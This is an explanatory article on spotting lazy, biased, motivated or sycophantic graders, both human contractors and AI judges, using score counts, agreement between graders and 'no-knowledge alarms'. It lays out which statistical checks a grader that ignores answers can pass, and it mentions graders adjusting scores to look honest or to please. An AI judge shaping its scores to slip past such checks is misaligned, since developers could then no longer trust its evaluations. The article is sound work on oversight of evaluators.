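# Using score distributions to detect lazy or motivated graders in AI evaluation

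## Graders, their scores and the ways they fail

AI developers score their systems' answers to train the systems and to compare them with one another. Sometimes a program can do the scoring by running the code that the system wrote or checking a number against a known solution. Most answers can't be checked this way, so a person or another AI system has to judge them. A *grader* is a person or AI system that scores answers by judging them.

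Some graders do not try, and others have reasons to score high or low. A developer with an answer key could catch both by comparing their scores with the correct ones. Otherwise, the developer can only examine the scores themselves, looking at how often a grader uses each value, how closely its scores agree with other graders' scores for the same answers, and how they differ between groups of answers. Psychologists have worked on the same problem for about a century, because armies, schools and employers also rate people on things that nobody can measure directly. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, traced the problem to the early 1920s, when Kingsbury described raters who score everybody high or low and raters with a "fear of making distinctions".

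### Who grades, and what the scores do

Contractors do much of the human grading. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described a project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

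People are too slow to score every answer that a system produces during training, so developers often collect human preferences on a sample of answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives higher scores to the sort of answer that people preferred. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to make the system more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls this the dominant way of evaluating language models. Some judges are a single call to a model. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers more elaborate judges that use tools, keep a memory, plan their checks and work in groups.

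AI judges also supply training signals, usually by way of a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubric-based training as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks such as clinical advice and creative writing. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. For each criterion *k*, with weight *w*ₖ, the judge sees the prompt *x*, the answer *o* and the criterion, and returns a verdict *z*ₖ, True or False. The reward is

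$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 for a True verdict and 0 for a False one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for explaining the dose, and −2 for recommending something dangerous. An answer that names the drug, skips the dose and adds a dangerous tip earns (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375. Now let the judge stop reading and return True every time. Every answer earns (5 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.75, good or bad, and training has nothing to work with: as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out, the training algorithm cannot distinguish answers that receive the same score.

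The harm a bad grader does probably depends on the kind of error it makes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards make training depend strongly on the quality of the judge, yet according to its subtitle, training is robust to erroneous rewards. These can both be true, because errors unrelated to the answer tend to cancel out over many answers, though they slow learning. But a judge that gives long answers an extra tick trains the system to write long answers.

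### Why the answer key is missing

*Ground truth* is the correct score for each item, if one exists. An explanation, a recommendation or a story may not have one, because it can be accurate but badly organised, or complete but dull, and people weigh these qualities differently. This is the common case. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that no program can verify correctness for the vast majority of real-world tasks.

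Other tasks may have a correct score that people cannot reliably find. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture contain one. On the fuzzy tasks that the paper classes as hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of an AI system. Hiring more raters or paying them better would not produce an answer key for these tasks, because the raters may share the flaw. According to the paper, training on human approval also leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

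The volume of work can also cause graders to fail. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging at a three-day AI safety contest that drew 234 entries. The suggested judging time was twenty to thirty minutes per entry, so reading every entry once would take between 78 and 117 hours. AI systems write faster than contestants do, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more when they are under pressure to review AI-generated research quickly.

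Developers make up for missing ground truth in two ways. They can mix in *gold items*, which have known correct scores, but these tend to come from tasks with clear-cut answers because each one needs an answer key. They can also use the graders' own scores as the ground truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most existing pipelines either treat the output of AI judges as ground truth or apply rough corrections to it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) observe that many benchmarks that test AI judges also rely on AI judges, because ground truth for open-ended judgements is expensive.

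### The score table and three ways to read it

Scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each item and a column for each grader. Saal and colleagues laid out employee ratings in the same way. They considered a complete table, in which every rater scores every person on every aspect of the job, ideal but seldom feasible outside a laboratory. In the small, complete table below, three graders each pass or fail six answers, three from developer X and three from developer Y.

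| Item | Developer | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | X | pass | fail | pass |
| 3 | X | fail | pass | pass |
| 4 | Y | pass | fail | pass |
| 5 | Y | pass | pass | fail |
| 6 | Y | fail | pass | fail |

The *single-grader distribution* is how often one grader uses each score, regardless of which item got which score. Statisticians call it the marginal distribution. All three graders gave four passes and two fails, so this distribution can't be used to tell them apart.

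The *joint distribution* records how often each combination of scores occurs when several graders score the same items. Taken two graders at a time, it looks like this:

| Combination | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the first-named passes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second-named passes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both fail | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and C give the same verdict on four items out of six. B matches each of them on only two.

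A *conditional distribution* is the distribution of one grader's scores within one group of items or one context. For example, graders A and B each pass two of the three answers from developer X and two of the three from developer Y, while grader C passes all three from X and one of the three from Y.

Suppose an answer key shows that items 1, 2, 4 and 5 are good, item 5 only narrowly. Then A is honest and accurate. B graded at random, with passes more likely than fails. C can judge quality, but applied a lower standard to X, passing a bad answer, and a higher standard to Y, failing a borderline good one.

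The table also fits another reading. If C's column contains the true verdicts, then C is the accurate grader, X does write better answers, and A has made two mistakes. Even with more items, choosing between these readings would require outside knowledge or an assumption about how honest graders behave. Six items are also far too few for any conclusion, since an honest grader with ordinary errors could produce any of these columns.

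A larger version of the contrast between A and B is a useful test for any proposed method. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are good. An honest grader passes those 700 and fails the rest. A second grader reads nothing and passes each answer with probability 0.7. Both pass about 70% of the answers, but the second grader passes, on average, 490 good answers and 210 bad ones, the same proportions as in the full set.

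### Two questions that separate the faults

Let *S* be the score, *Q* the quality of the item, and *Z* everything else that might matter, such as who wrote the answer, how long it is, where it came in the pile, and what the person paying for the scores hopes to hear. A grader's behaviour is a set of probabilities P(*S* | *Q*, *Z*), the chance of each score given the quality and the circumstances. We can mostly define the faults by whether the scores change when *Q* varies and *Z* is fixed, and whether they change when *Z* varies and *Q* is fixed. The last column of the table supplies the rest of the definitions.

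| Grader | Do scores depend on quality? | Do they depend on anything else? | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No, apart from random error | Nothing |
| Lazy | Little or not at all | Perhaps, on some cheap cue | The grader is saving effort |
| Biased | Usually | Yes, systematically | Nothing; any cause will do |
| Motivated | Usually | Yes, on whatever serves its other end | The grader can judge quality and shifts scores for that end |
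| Sycophantic | Usually | Yes, on what someone seems to want to hear | As for motivated; pleasing is the end |
| Collapsed | Hardly | Hardly | Nothing; nearly every item gets the same score |

A motivated grader is one kind of biased grader, and a sycophantic grader is one kind of motivated grader. A grader in any of the other categories may also be collapsed. For example, a lazy grader is collapsed if it gives everything a 4, but not if it picks scores at random. Crowdsourcing researchers would call both of these lazy graders spammers, their term for raters whose labels carry no information about the items.

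An AI judge saves effort, in the sense used here, when it could have used more of the answer or checked a claim in it but produced a score without doing so. This doesn't imply anything about whether the judge finds grading tedious.

Neither question reveals one common fault, a constant tendency to score lower than other graders (*severity*) or higher (*leniency*). A severe grader's scores can follow quality perfectly and depend on nothing else, yet still be a point too low. A motive can also shift every score equally. If a manager adds a point to everybody's appraisal to keep the peace, the motive is the same for every row of the table, so nothing in the table varies with it. It would show only if the circumstances changed, for instance if the appraisals became secret. Similarly, to test whether an AI judge softens its verdicts, researchers can change only what the judge is told about their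 consequences.

Human motives are often less uniform than the manager's. According to HKUST's (2010) summary of a study by Xiaoye May Wang, Kin Fai Ellick Wong and Jessica Kwong, raters inflate some people's performance ratings and deflate others' to suit their own goals, and how they do so depends on how well the person performs. So the way a motivated grader shifts a score can depend on the quality of the work. For example, a rater who wants a group to look equal would raise the scores of weak performers and lower those of strong ones. This causes *compression*, in which the scores span less of the scale than the differences in quality warrant.

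### Hard cases

An honest grader scoring a batch of equally good answers gives them all the same score, say 4, just as a collapsed grader would. The two graders differ only in what they would do if quality varied, so no statistic computed from this batch can separate them. Saal and colleagues met the same difficulty where many raters score a single person, as when students rate their teacher. A high average may mean that the raters are lenient or that the teacher is excellent, and a narrow spread is just as ambiguous. The remedy is to give the grader items that differ in quality, which requires some idea of which items differ.

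A conscientious rater can look biased because she holds a minority view of quality. If most raters like warm, full answers and she thinks a good answer is short, she may read everything with care and score by quality as she understands it. Measured against the majority's idea of quality, though, her scores depend on length. The two questions can be answered only once somebody has settled what quality means, and a view isn't right just because most raters hold it. Saal and colleagues cite data from Buckner suggesting that high agreement between raters need not mean valid ratings, and that disagreement may even go with validity. They also cite data from Borman suggesting that training raters to avoid one familiar error made them agree less and rate more accurately. Unlike a coin-flipper, the minority rater should give much the same scores if she rates the same answers again next month.

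Another lazy grader is a capable judge that reads only the first line of each answer. On an ordinary batch its scores will still track quality, because answers that open well often continue well. The fault shows only when two answers have the same opening and one goes wrong later, since the judge gives both the same score. Something similar happens in practice. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of how verbose various AI systems were. The AI judges' ratings had a correlation of .87 with the raw length of the text, against .44 for the human ratings. Length is a fair clue to verbosity, so this does not prove that the judges measured only length, but it does show how closely scores can follow a feature that can be measured without reading the text. Two judges that use the same shortcut will also agree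 with each other, so the joint distribution of their scores will make them look reliable.

A judge may try as hard as it can and still be too weak to see differences in quality. If two proofs are both beyond it, its scores will not depend on which one is correct. Such a judge is not lazy, and it lacks the ability that a motivated grader has. Its scores may look exactly like those of a strong judge that made little effort, so telling the two apart requires changing the conditions. Easier items should bring the weak judge's scores into line with quality. More pay or closer checks might do the same for a lazy human rater, but should do little for one who cannot see the difference.

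Some real graders are also hard to classify. Schipper read seven reports in one long evening and the eighth the next day. Using a script to check himself, he found that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. His scores depended on position in the pile, which makes him biased under the definition, though he had no motive and was being unusually careful. The contractors in Cox's second article who lost their jobs for having a chatbot do the rating did save effort. But their scores depended on quality to the extent that the chatbot's did, so a test for scores unrelated to quality might well miss them. According to the document Cox obtained, reviewers should go by the overall pattern of a contractor's work. The warning signs include repetitive wording and tasks finished very fast, neither of which appears in a score table.

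### Patterns and causes

"Lazy" and "motivated" describe causes of a grader's behaviour, but a score table shows only patterns, and the classical vocabulary of rating research mostly describes those patterns. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) studies five effects, none of which specifies a cause: leniency or severity, central tendency (scores that cluster around the middle of the scale), randomness, halo (one overall impression that influences the score on every criterion), and severity that differs from group to group. Researchers have since applied the same vocabulary to AI judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), for example, audits AI judges of essays for severity, halo and instability between versions.

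Random-looking scores can come from laziness, lack of ability or bad working conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the complaints of data workers in the United States. Even a diligent rater will scatter scores if she does not know what the scale means. Clustered scores have at least as many explanations. One is the tendency of language models to favour particular numbers whatever text they are scoring, which is much stronger than any similar tendency in people. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) deals with this bias. A model that favours 8 will give many 8s even if it is neither lazy nor motivated.

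In a study by Feuer and colleagues, even the second question remains unanswered. They had four AI judges compare answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and also give an overall verdict. They measured how much of the variation in verdicts the five criterion scores could explain. For GPT-4o-mini, 26% of the variation remained unexplained, and for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode, around 90% did. The judges may have weighed something that the rubric left out, or the verdicts may have been mostly noise. The scores for the separate criteria were also closely related, with most correlations above .93. A halo effect could produce this pattern, but so could a batch of answers in which the correct ones happen to be the well-written ones.

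The same person can also be both a lazy and a motivated grader. A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that he or she would either pay no attention and choose at random, or deliberately pick the worst answer as sabotage. The random choices were lazy grading, but the sabotage was motivated grading, because the contractor had to read and judge the answers to find the worst one. Those choices depended strongly on quality, in reverse. If all the scores were combined, the contractor would appear to be grading slightly worse than chance.

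Even the pattern found in the scores depends on which statistic is used. Downey, Lahey and Saal had police sergeants rate their subordinates on two kinds of rating form to see which gave better ratings. One form showed less leniency when measured by average scores, but the other showed less when measured by skewness. Different measures of halo also gave conflicting results.

The most discouraging evidence on whether score patterns reveal accuracy comes from *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989). It pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants to compare the usual measures of halo, leniency and narrow range with measures of rating accuracy. The average correlation was .05, and the 90th percentile was only .11. The paper advises against using these error measures as indirect signs of accuracy. Its evidence covers only those three families of measures in human raters, so it doesn't rule out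 that other features of the scores, such as whether one grader's scores help predict another's, are better signs of accuracy.

The remaining question is which faults show up in which distributions. For each fault, the developer needs to know whether it changes how often a grader gives each score, how well its scores agree with other graders' scores, or how its scores shift between groups and contexts, and which innocent explanations would produce the same change. This is harder to work out when the grader knows which of these distributions the developer inspects and adjusts its scores to make them look honest.

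## What can be proved from the counts of scores alone

A grader's pass rate depends both on how good the answers are and on how well the grader judges them. Let *p* be the share of good answers in a batch, *a* the chance that the grader passes a good answer, and *b* the chance that it fails a bad one. Good answers add *pa* to the pass rate. Bad answers make up 1 − *p* of the batch, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction 1 − *b* of them, so the pass rate *r* is

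$$r = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The developer can count *r* and nothing else in this equation.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests, with infected patients in place of good answers. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) points out that the equation has three parameters, while the share of positive tests provides "only one piece of information". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the equation to AI judges. Developers commonly summarise these judges' verdicts as the fraction of answers judged correct.

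### Three graders with the same pass rate

The honest grader in the earlier example never made a mistake. A more realistic one passes 90% of good answers and fails 90% of bad ones. The table compares it with a grader that passes 70% of answers at random and a lenient grader that happened to get a poor batch. Each grades 1,000 answers, and the counts are averages.

| Grader | *p* | *a* | *b* | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Share of passes that are good |
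|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 675 | 25 | 96% |
| Coin-tossing | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 525 | 175 | 75% |
| Lenient, poor batch | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 400 | 300 | 57% |

All three graders pass 700 answers. A developer who kept only the passed answers would keep 25 bad ones from the honest grader and 300 from the lenient one.

A little algebra shows what separates them:

$$r = (1-b) + p\,(a+b-1)$$

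The quantity *a* + *b* − 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*, measures how strongly the pass rate responds to the quality of the batch. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes that developers check it before they trust any estimate built on an AI judge. *J* is 0.8 for the honest grader and 0.5 for the lenient one. For the coin-tosser it is 0, so *p* drops out of the equation and the pass rate stays at 70% however good the answers are. *J* is also 0 for a judge that passes everything, an extreme case that Lee and colleagues use. For that judge, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the pass rate is 100% for every batch. A saboteur, like the contractor who picked the worst answers, has a negative *J*.

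Even when a grader's *J* is high, a single pass can be weak evidence that an answer is good. Lewis and Torgerson describe a blood test for bovine tuberculosis that detects about 91% of infected cattle and clears 96.5% of healthy ones. In a herd where just under 1% of the animals are infected, a cow that tests positive has only a 20% chance of having the disease. Most of the positives come from healthy animals because there are so many more of them. A grader looking for a few excellent answers in a poor batch has the same problem.

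### Why one distribution cannot establish quality

No statistic that uses only one grader's distribution can separate the three graders in this example, for the following reason.

1. If scores are pass or fail, the single-grader distribution consists of the pass rate *r*.
2. Whatever pass rate an honest grader produces, a grader that ignores the answers can produce it too, by passing each one with probability *r*. This grader has *a* = *r* and *b* = 1 − *r*, and the identity then gives a pass rate of *r* for every value of *p*.
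3. A test that receives the same input for two graders has to give the same result for both.
4. So any test that clears the honest grader also clears the one that ignored the answers, and any test that flags the latter also flags the honest grader.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which also holds for longer scales. On a five-point scale, the lazy grader can still draw each score at random from the honest grader's distribution. The scale gives four independent frequencies instead of one, but if true quality also has five levels, the number of unknowns grows from 3 to 24, with 4 for the mix of items and 20 for the chances of each score at each quality level.

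Collecting more scores doesn't help either. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of *r*, but *r* is the same for both graders. The variation between batches doesn't distinguish them either. If the developer draws each batch of 1,000 at random from a large pool, the number of passes has a standard deviation of about 14.5 for both the honest grader and the coin-tosser.

The counts of scores rule out most of a grader's possible results, but they can't rule out that the grader was right on every item or wrong on every item. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) lists the 286 possible report cards for a grader that puts one of two labels on each of ten items. A report card gives the number of items that truly deserve each label and the number that the grader got right within each group. Once the developer knows that the grader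 used one label four times and the other six times, only 35 report cards remain, and they range from ten right answers to none. If a grader passes 700 of 1,000 answers, the counts exclude more than 99.8% of the report cards, but the rest still range from all right to all wrong. In the worst case, the batch has 300 good answers, and the grader fails all of them and passes the 700 bad ones.

That worst case is one example of a general pattern. If the meanings of "good" and "bad" are swapped, every explanation of the scores becomes another that fits equally well. The honest grader's 70% could also come from a batch that is only 25% good and a grader that is wrong nine times out of ten. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* (Kadane, 2026) shows that this ambiguity persists even when each patient takes several tests, because the data equally support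 the tests being generally good and all of them being catastrophically poor. To choose between these explanations, the analyst has to assume that the tests are better than chance.

Even without proof, a developer can estimate a grader's accuracy by using Bayesian methods to combine the observed pass rate with prior beliefs about how good the answers are and how graders behave. Lewis and Torgerson say that the one-test model is of practical use only in this way. But the estimates are then sensitive to the prior beliefs, as Kadane notes for patients who take a single test. So someone who calls a 70% pass rate healthy is mostly reporting what they already believed about the batch and the grader.

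### Outside knowledge that restores some power

Suppose the developer knows that 75% of the batch is good, perhaps because experts audited a random sample from the same source. The identity becomes 0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *b*) = 0.7. Then *a* must lie between 0.60 and 0.93, and the grader must have judged between 45% and 95% of all answers correctly. This excludes a perfect grader, but *b* can still be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin-tosser still fits the counts.

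Two batches with different known shares of good answers are far more informative. The honest grader passes 70% of a batch that is 75% good and 30% of one that is 25% good. Dividing the difference in pass rate by the difference in the share of good answers gives *J* = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the developer can then calculate *a* and *b* separately. The coin-tosser passes about 70% of both batches. This method assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in both batches, which could be false if, say, the bad answers in the poorer batch are easier to spot.

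Randomly assigning answers to graders helps even if nobody knows what share of the answers are good. Each grader then receives nearly the same share of good ones, so a large difference in pass rates has to come from the graders. The lenient grader passed 70% only because its batch was poor. Given a random batch that is 75% good, it would pass 87.5%, well above the honest grader's 70%. The developer would learn that the two apply different standards, but not which standard is right, and still couldn't tell the coin-tosser from the honest grader.

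A grader's own past can also help. If the developer has tested it on gold items and knows *a* and *b*, then solving the identity for *p* gives the share of good answers in a new batch:

$$p = \frac{r + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the honest grader and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the lenient one, which are the true shares. For the coin-tosser it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

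The same formula can show that a grader has changed. A grader with *a* = *b* = 0.9 should pass about 10% of a batch of bad answers and about 90% of a batch of good ones. If it now passes 97% of 1,000 answers, the formula implies that 109% of them are good. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the old error rates no longer apply. Lewis and Torgerson draw the same conclusion when the estimator returns a prevalence below zero or above one. A change from 70% to 85% would be harder to interpret, because better answers could explain it. It would be easier to interpret if other graders' pass rates on randomly assigned answers from the same pool had stayed the same.

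Lee and colleagues show that the estimator can still use a grader's record when the share of good answers changes, provided that the judge treats good and bad answers as it did before. Fiedler found that this condition can fail badly. In one test, the AI judge Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from two models. Its *J* was 0.38 on the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions it was 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that chance might explain. A low *J* also magnifies other errors, because the estimator divides by it. When *J* is 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimated share of good answers by about eleven points. In the biology test, using one record for both models put the weaker model ahead with statistical confidence.

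A record from one developer's answers may not transfer to another's, so each new source needs some gold items of its own. This removes part of the saving that made the method attractive.

### Proofs that need no answer key

Counts from two or more graders can prove something without any of this outside knowledge, as long as the graders scored the same items. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two graders who give different verdicts on an answer cannot both be right. The developer chooses a minimum accuracy and checks whether any possible answer key would let every grader reach it. If no key would, at least one grader is below the minimum. The check uses no knowledge of the subject or of how the graders work, hence the name "no-knowledge alarm".

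Suppose a generous grader passes 90 of 100 answers and a strict grader passes 30 of the same 100. The strict grader must have failed at least 60 of the answers that the generous grader passed. On each of these, exactly one of the two is wrong, so they make at least 60 errors between them. If both were at least 80% accurate, they would make at most 20 errors each, or 40 in total, so at least one of them is less than 80% accurate.

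Going through the possible keys gives the same result. If *G* answers are good, a grader that passes *M* answers makes at least |*M* − *G*| errors. For the generous grader to be 80% accurate, *G* must be at least 70, and for the strict grader it must be at most 50, so they can't both be 80% accurate. The highest accuracy both can reach is 70%, when 60 answers are good and each grader makes 30 errors.

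This used only how many answers each grader passed. In other cases the pass counts reveal nothing and the developer needs the joint distribution. Let two graders each pass 50 of 100 answers. As far as the pass counts go, both could be perfect. But now suppose the item-by-item scores show that they disagree on 50 answers:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 25 | 25 |
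| First grader fails | 25 | 25 |

Between them, they make at least 50 errors, again more than the 40 they would make at 80% accuracy. In general, two graders who disagree on *D* of *n* items cannot both be more accurate than 1 − *D*/(2*n*), which is 75% here.

If the honest grader and the coin-tosser grade the same 1,000 answers, both pass about 700, so an alarm based on pass counts would almost certainly not go off. But they disagree on about 420 answers, just above the 400 that two 80% accurate graders could reach, so an alarm based on joint counts usually would. This would prove only that the two graders are not both more than 79% accurate, when in fact the honest grader is 90% accurate and the coin-tosser 60%. Two independent coin-tossers would also disagree on about 420 answers and set off the same alarm. Measures of chance-corrected agreement explicitly compare graders' agreement with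 what coin-tossing would produce, and joint counts from three graders can be used to work out each one's accuracy if their errors are unrelated.

### A test on real AI judges

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) tested the method on three AI judges. Each judge graded 281 answers by Google's PaLM 2 to arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. Mistral Large marked 27 as incorrect, Claude Haiku 146 and GPT-4 Turbo 234.

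The requirement was that each judge be right on more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones. A minimum for each label rules out some judges that a minimum for overall accuracy can accept. For example, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate on a batch that is 90% good, yet it catches none of the bad answers. NTQR's *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations*, part of the documentation for a software package that implements these alarms, offers both kinds of requirement.

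Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so it could have caught more than half of the incorrect ones only if there were at most 53. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as correct, so it could have recognised more than half of the correct ones only if there were at most 93, which would leave at least 188 incorrect. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the judges was failing.

These problems did have an answer key, which shows that 237 of the answers were incorrect. Mistral Large caught 26 of them. GPT-4 Turbo caught 211 but recognised only 21 of the 44 correct answers, so it also missed the requirement, though narrowly. The alarm was correct, but it did not show that Mistral Large had accepted almost every answer while GPT-4 Turbo had graded 83% of them correctly.

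The alarm can fail to go off even when a grader is performing badly. Claude Haiku met the requirement on both labels, while Mistral Large missed 211 of 237 errors. The alarm did not go off when the method paired them, because a key with 50 incorrect answers, for example, would have let both pass. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues therefore say that the alarm can never prove that all the graders are working correctly.

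They also say that knowledge of the item mix can justify the alarm. In this case, if the developer had known only that more than 53 of the 281 answers were incorrect, Mistral Large's own count of 27 would have proved that it was failing, without another judge.

### An error in the published example, and the method's limits

The main demonstration in Corrada-Emmanuel's paper on no-knowledge alarms is mistaken. Two graders compared 25 pairs of answers, choosing "model a", "model b" or "tie" for each, and the paper concludes that no answer key lets both exceed 50% accuracy on every label. But the paper's own joint counts allow a key with 4 "model a", 16 "model b" and 5 ties. Under that key, one grader gets 3/4, 10/16 and 5/5 right, and the other gets 4/4, 16/16 and 3/5. The follow-up on disagreeing experts repeats the example with a threshold of 46%, and the same key refutes that version too.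 The method's logic is still sound, because an alarm is valid whenever a complete search finds no key that puts both graders above the threshold on every label.

NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* says that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can run such searches in under a second, though it describes the software as suitable only for research and education for now. The harder practical problem is that graders' counts have to differ a good deal before they prove anything. NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers* gives a ten-item example with the same requirement of more than half right on each label. If one grader uses a label twice and another uses it eight times, no answer key lets both meet the requirement. If they use it two and three times, there is no alarm.

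An alarm doesn't show which grader is at fault. If one grader passes 90 of 100 answers and the other passes 30, the generous grader could be perfect and the strict one 40% accurate if 90 of the answers are good, or the reverse if 30 are. The result also applies only to the answers in the batch. A grader that is right 82% of the time in the long run can fall below 80% on a particular hundred answers, and an alarm on that batch would be correct.

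These proofs all assume that each item has a correct score. If two raters have different, defensible ideas of a good answer, the alarm shows only that no single answer key suits both. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests using the same arithmetic to examine answer keys from human experts. Experts who compared AI answers for the benchmark MT-Bench agreed about 80% of the time. Two experts who disagree on 20% of items cannot both be more than 90% accurate, which limits how far anyone should trust a key that treats both as authorities.

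The alarms cannot detect errors that the graders share. If two copies of a judge pass every answer, both would be perfectly accurate under a key in which every answer is good, so the alarm would not go off even if the developer required 100% accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend using enough graders that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once, but no number of AI judges that share a shortcut provides that protection.

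## Narrow, generous and clustered scores from AI judges

AI judges often score on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, which gives a developer a histogram instead of a single pass rate. These histograms often look suspicious, with scores that pile up on one or two values, leave the ends of the scale empty, or are nearly all high. The shape can show that scores are too bunched to be useful and suggest what to check next. It can't establish whether a judge read the answers, because a grader could produce the same histogram by drawing scores at random.

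### Measuring spread

Suppose a judge scores a large batch of answers out of 10, and 90% of the answers get an 8, 5% get a 7 and 5% get a 9. The judge has used three of the ten possible scores. The mean score is 8, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean, is 0.32. Two answers picked at random have a 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05², or about 82%, chance of having the same score.

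*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the next score is. If the judge gives score *s* a fraction *p*ₛ of the time, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log_2 p_s$$

For this judge the 8s contribute 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137, and the 7s and 9s contribute 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.216 each, so *H* is 0.57 bits. Entropy ranges from 0, for a judge that gives everything an 8, to log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the maximum for a ten-point scale, for a judge that uses all ten scores equally often.

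| Judge | Mean | Standard deviation | Values used | Tied pairs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% 8s, 5% 7s, 5% 9s | 8.0 | 0.32 | 3 of 10 | 82% | 0.57 |
| Half 1s, half 10s | 5.5 | 4.50 | 2 of 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
| All ten scores equally often | 5.5 | 2.87 | 10 of 10 | 10% | 3.32 |

The judge in the middle row has the largest standard deviation but a low entropy, because standard deviation depends on how far apart the scores are, while entropy depends only on how often each score occurs. None of the five measures depends on which answer got which score.

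### Scoring the same answer twice

A histogram can be wide because the judge gives different scores to different answers, or because it gives different scores to the same answer each time it grades it. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so scores for the same answer can vary a lot. The developer can separate the two kinds of spread by having the judge score every answer several times. The total variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the variance of the answers' average scores plus the average variance among repeated scores of the same answer.

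This helps distinguish the honest grader from the coin-tosser when both pass 70% of answers. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, both have a total variance of 0.21. If the honest grader reaches the same verdict on an answer every time, all of its variance is between answers, while all of the coin-tosser's is within answers. Two of the coin-tosser's verdicts on the same answer agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so repeated scoring can expose it without an answer key or a second grader. But this catches only a grader that tosses a new coin each time, and would miss a judge that passes every long answer, because that judge's verdicts don't change when it scores the same answer again.

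AI judges vary widely in how consistently they score the same answer. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score each of a large set of chatbot answers ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score for a given answer 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. Most of the scores fell in a narrow range near the top of the scale, so a one-point change between repeated scores could be as large as the difference between a good answer and a poor one.

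Perfect repetition isn't good evidence either. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 AI judges give the same verdict when the developer rewords the question. A reviewer of an earlier version pointed out that a judge answering "yes" to everything would get a perfect mark. The new version therefore reports the entropy of each judge's verdicts on each task. The lowest value was 0.881 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit on a task with two possible answers, so none of the judges gave the same answer to nearly everything.

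A 70/30 split also has an entropy of 0.881 bits, so the honest grader and the coin-tosser would both have passed this check, and a fair coin would have scored the highest possible value. Entropy works better combined with repeated grading, because high entropy rules out a judge that always says yes, and high self-agreement rules out one that tosses a fresh coin each time. A judge that passes both checks is responding consistently either to quality or to something else.

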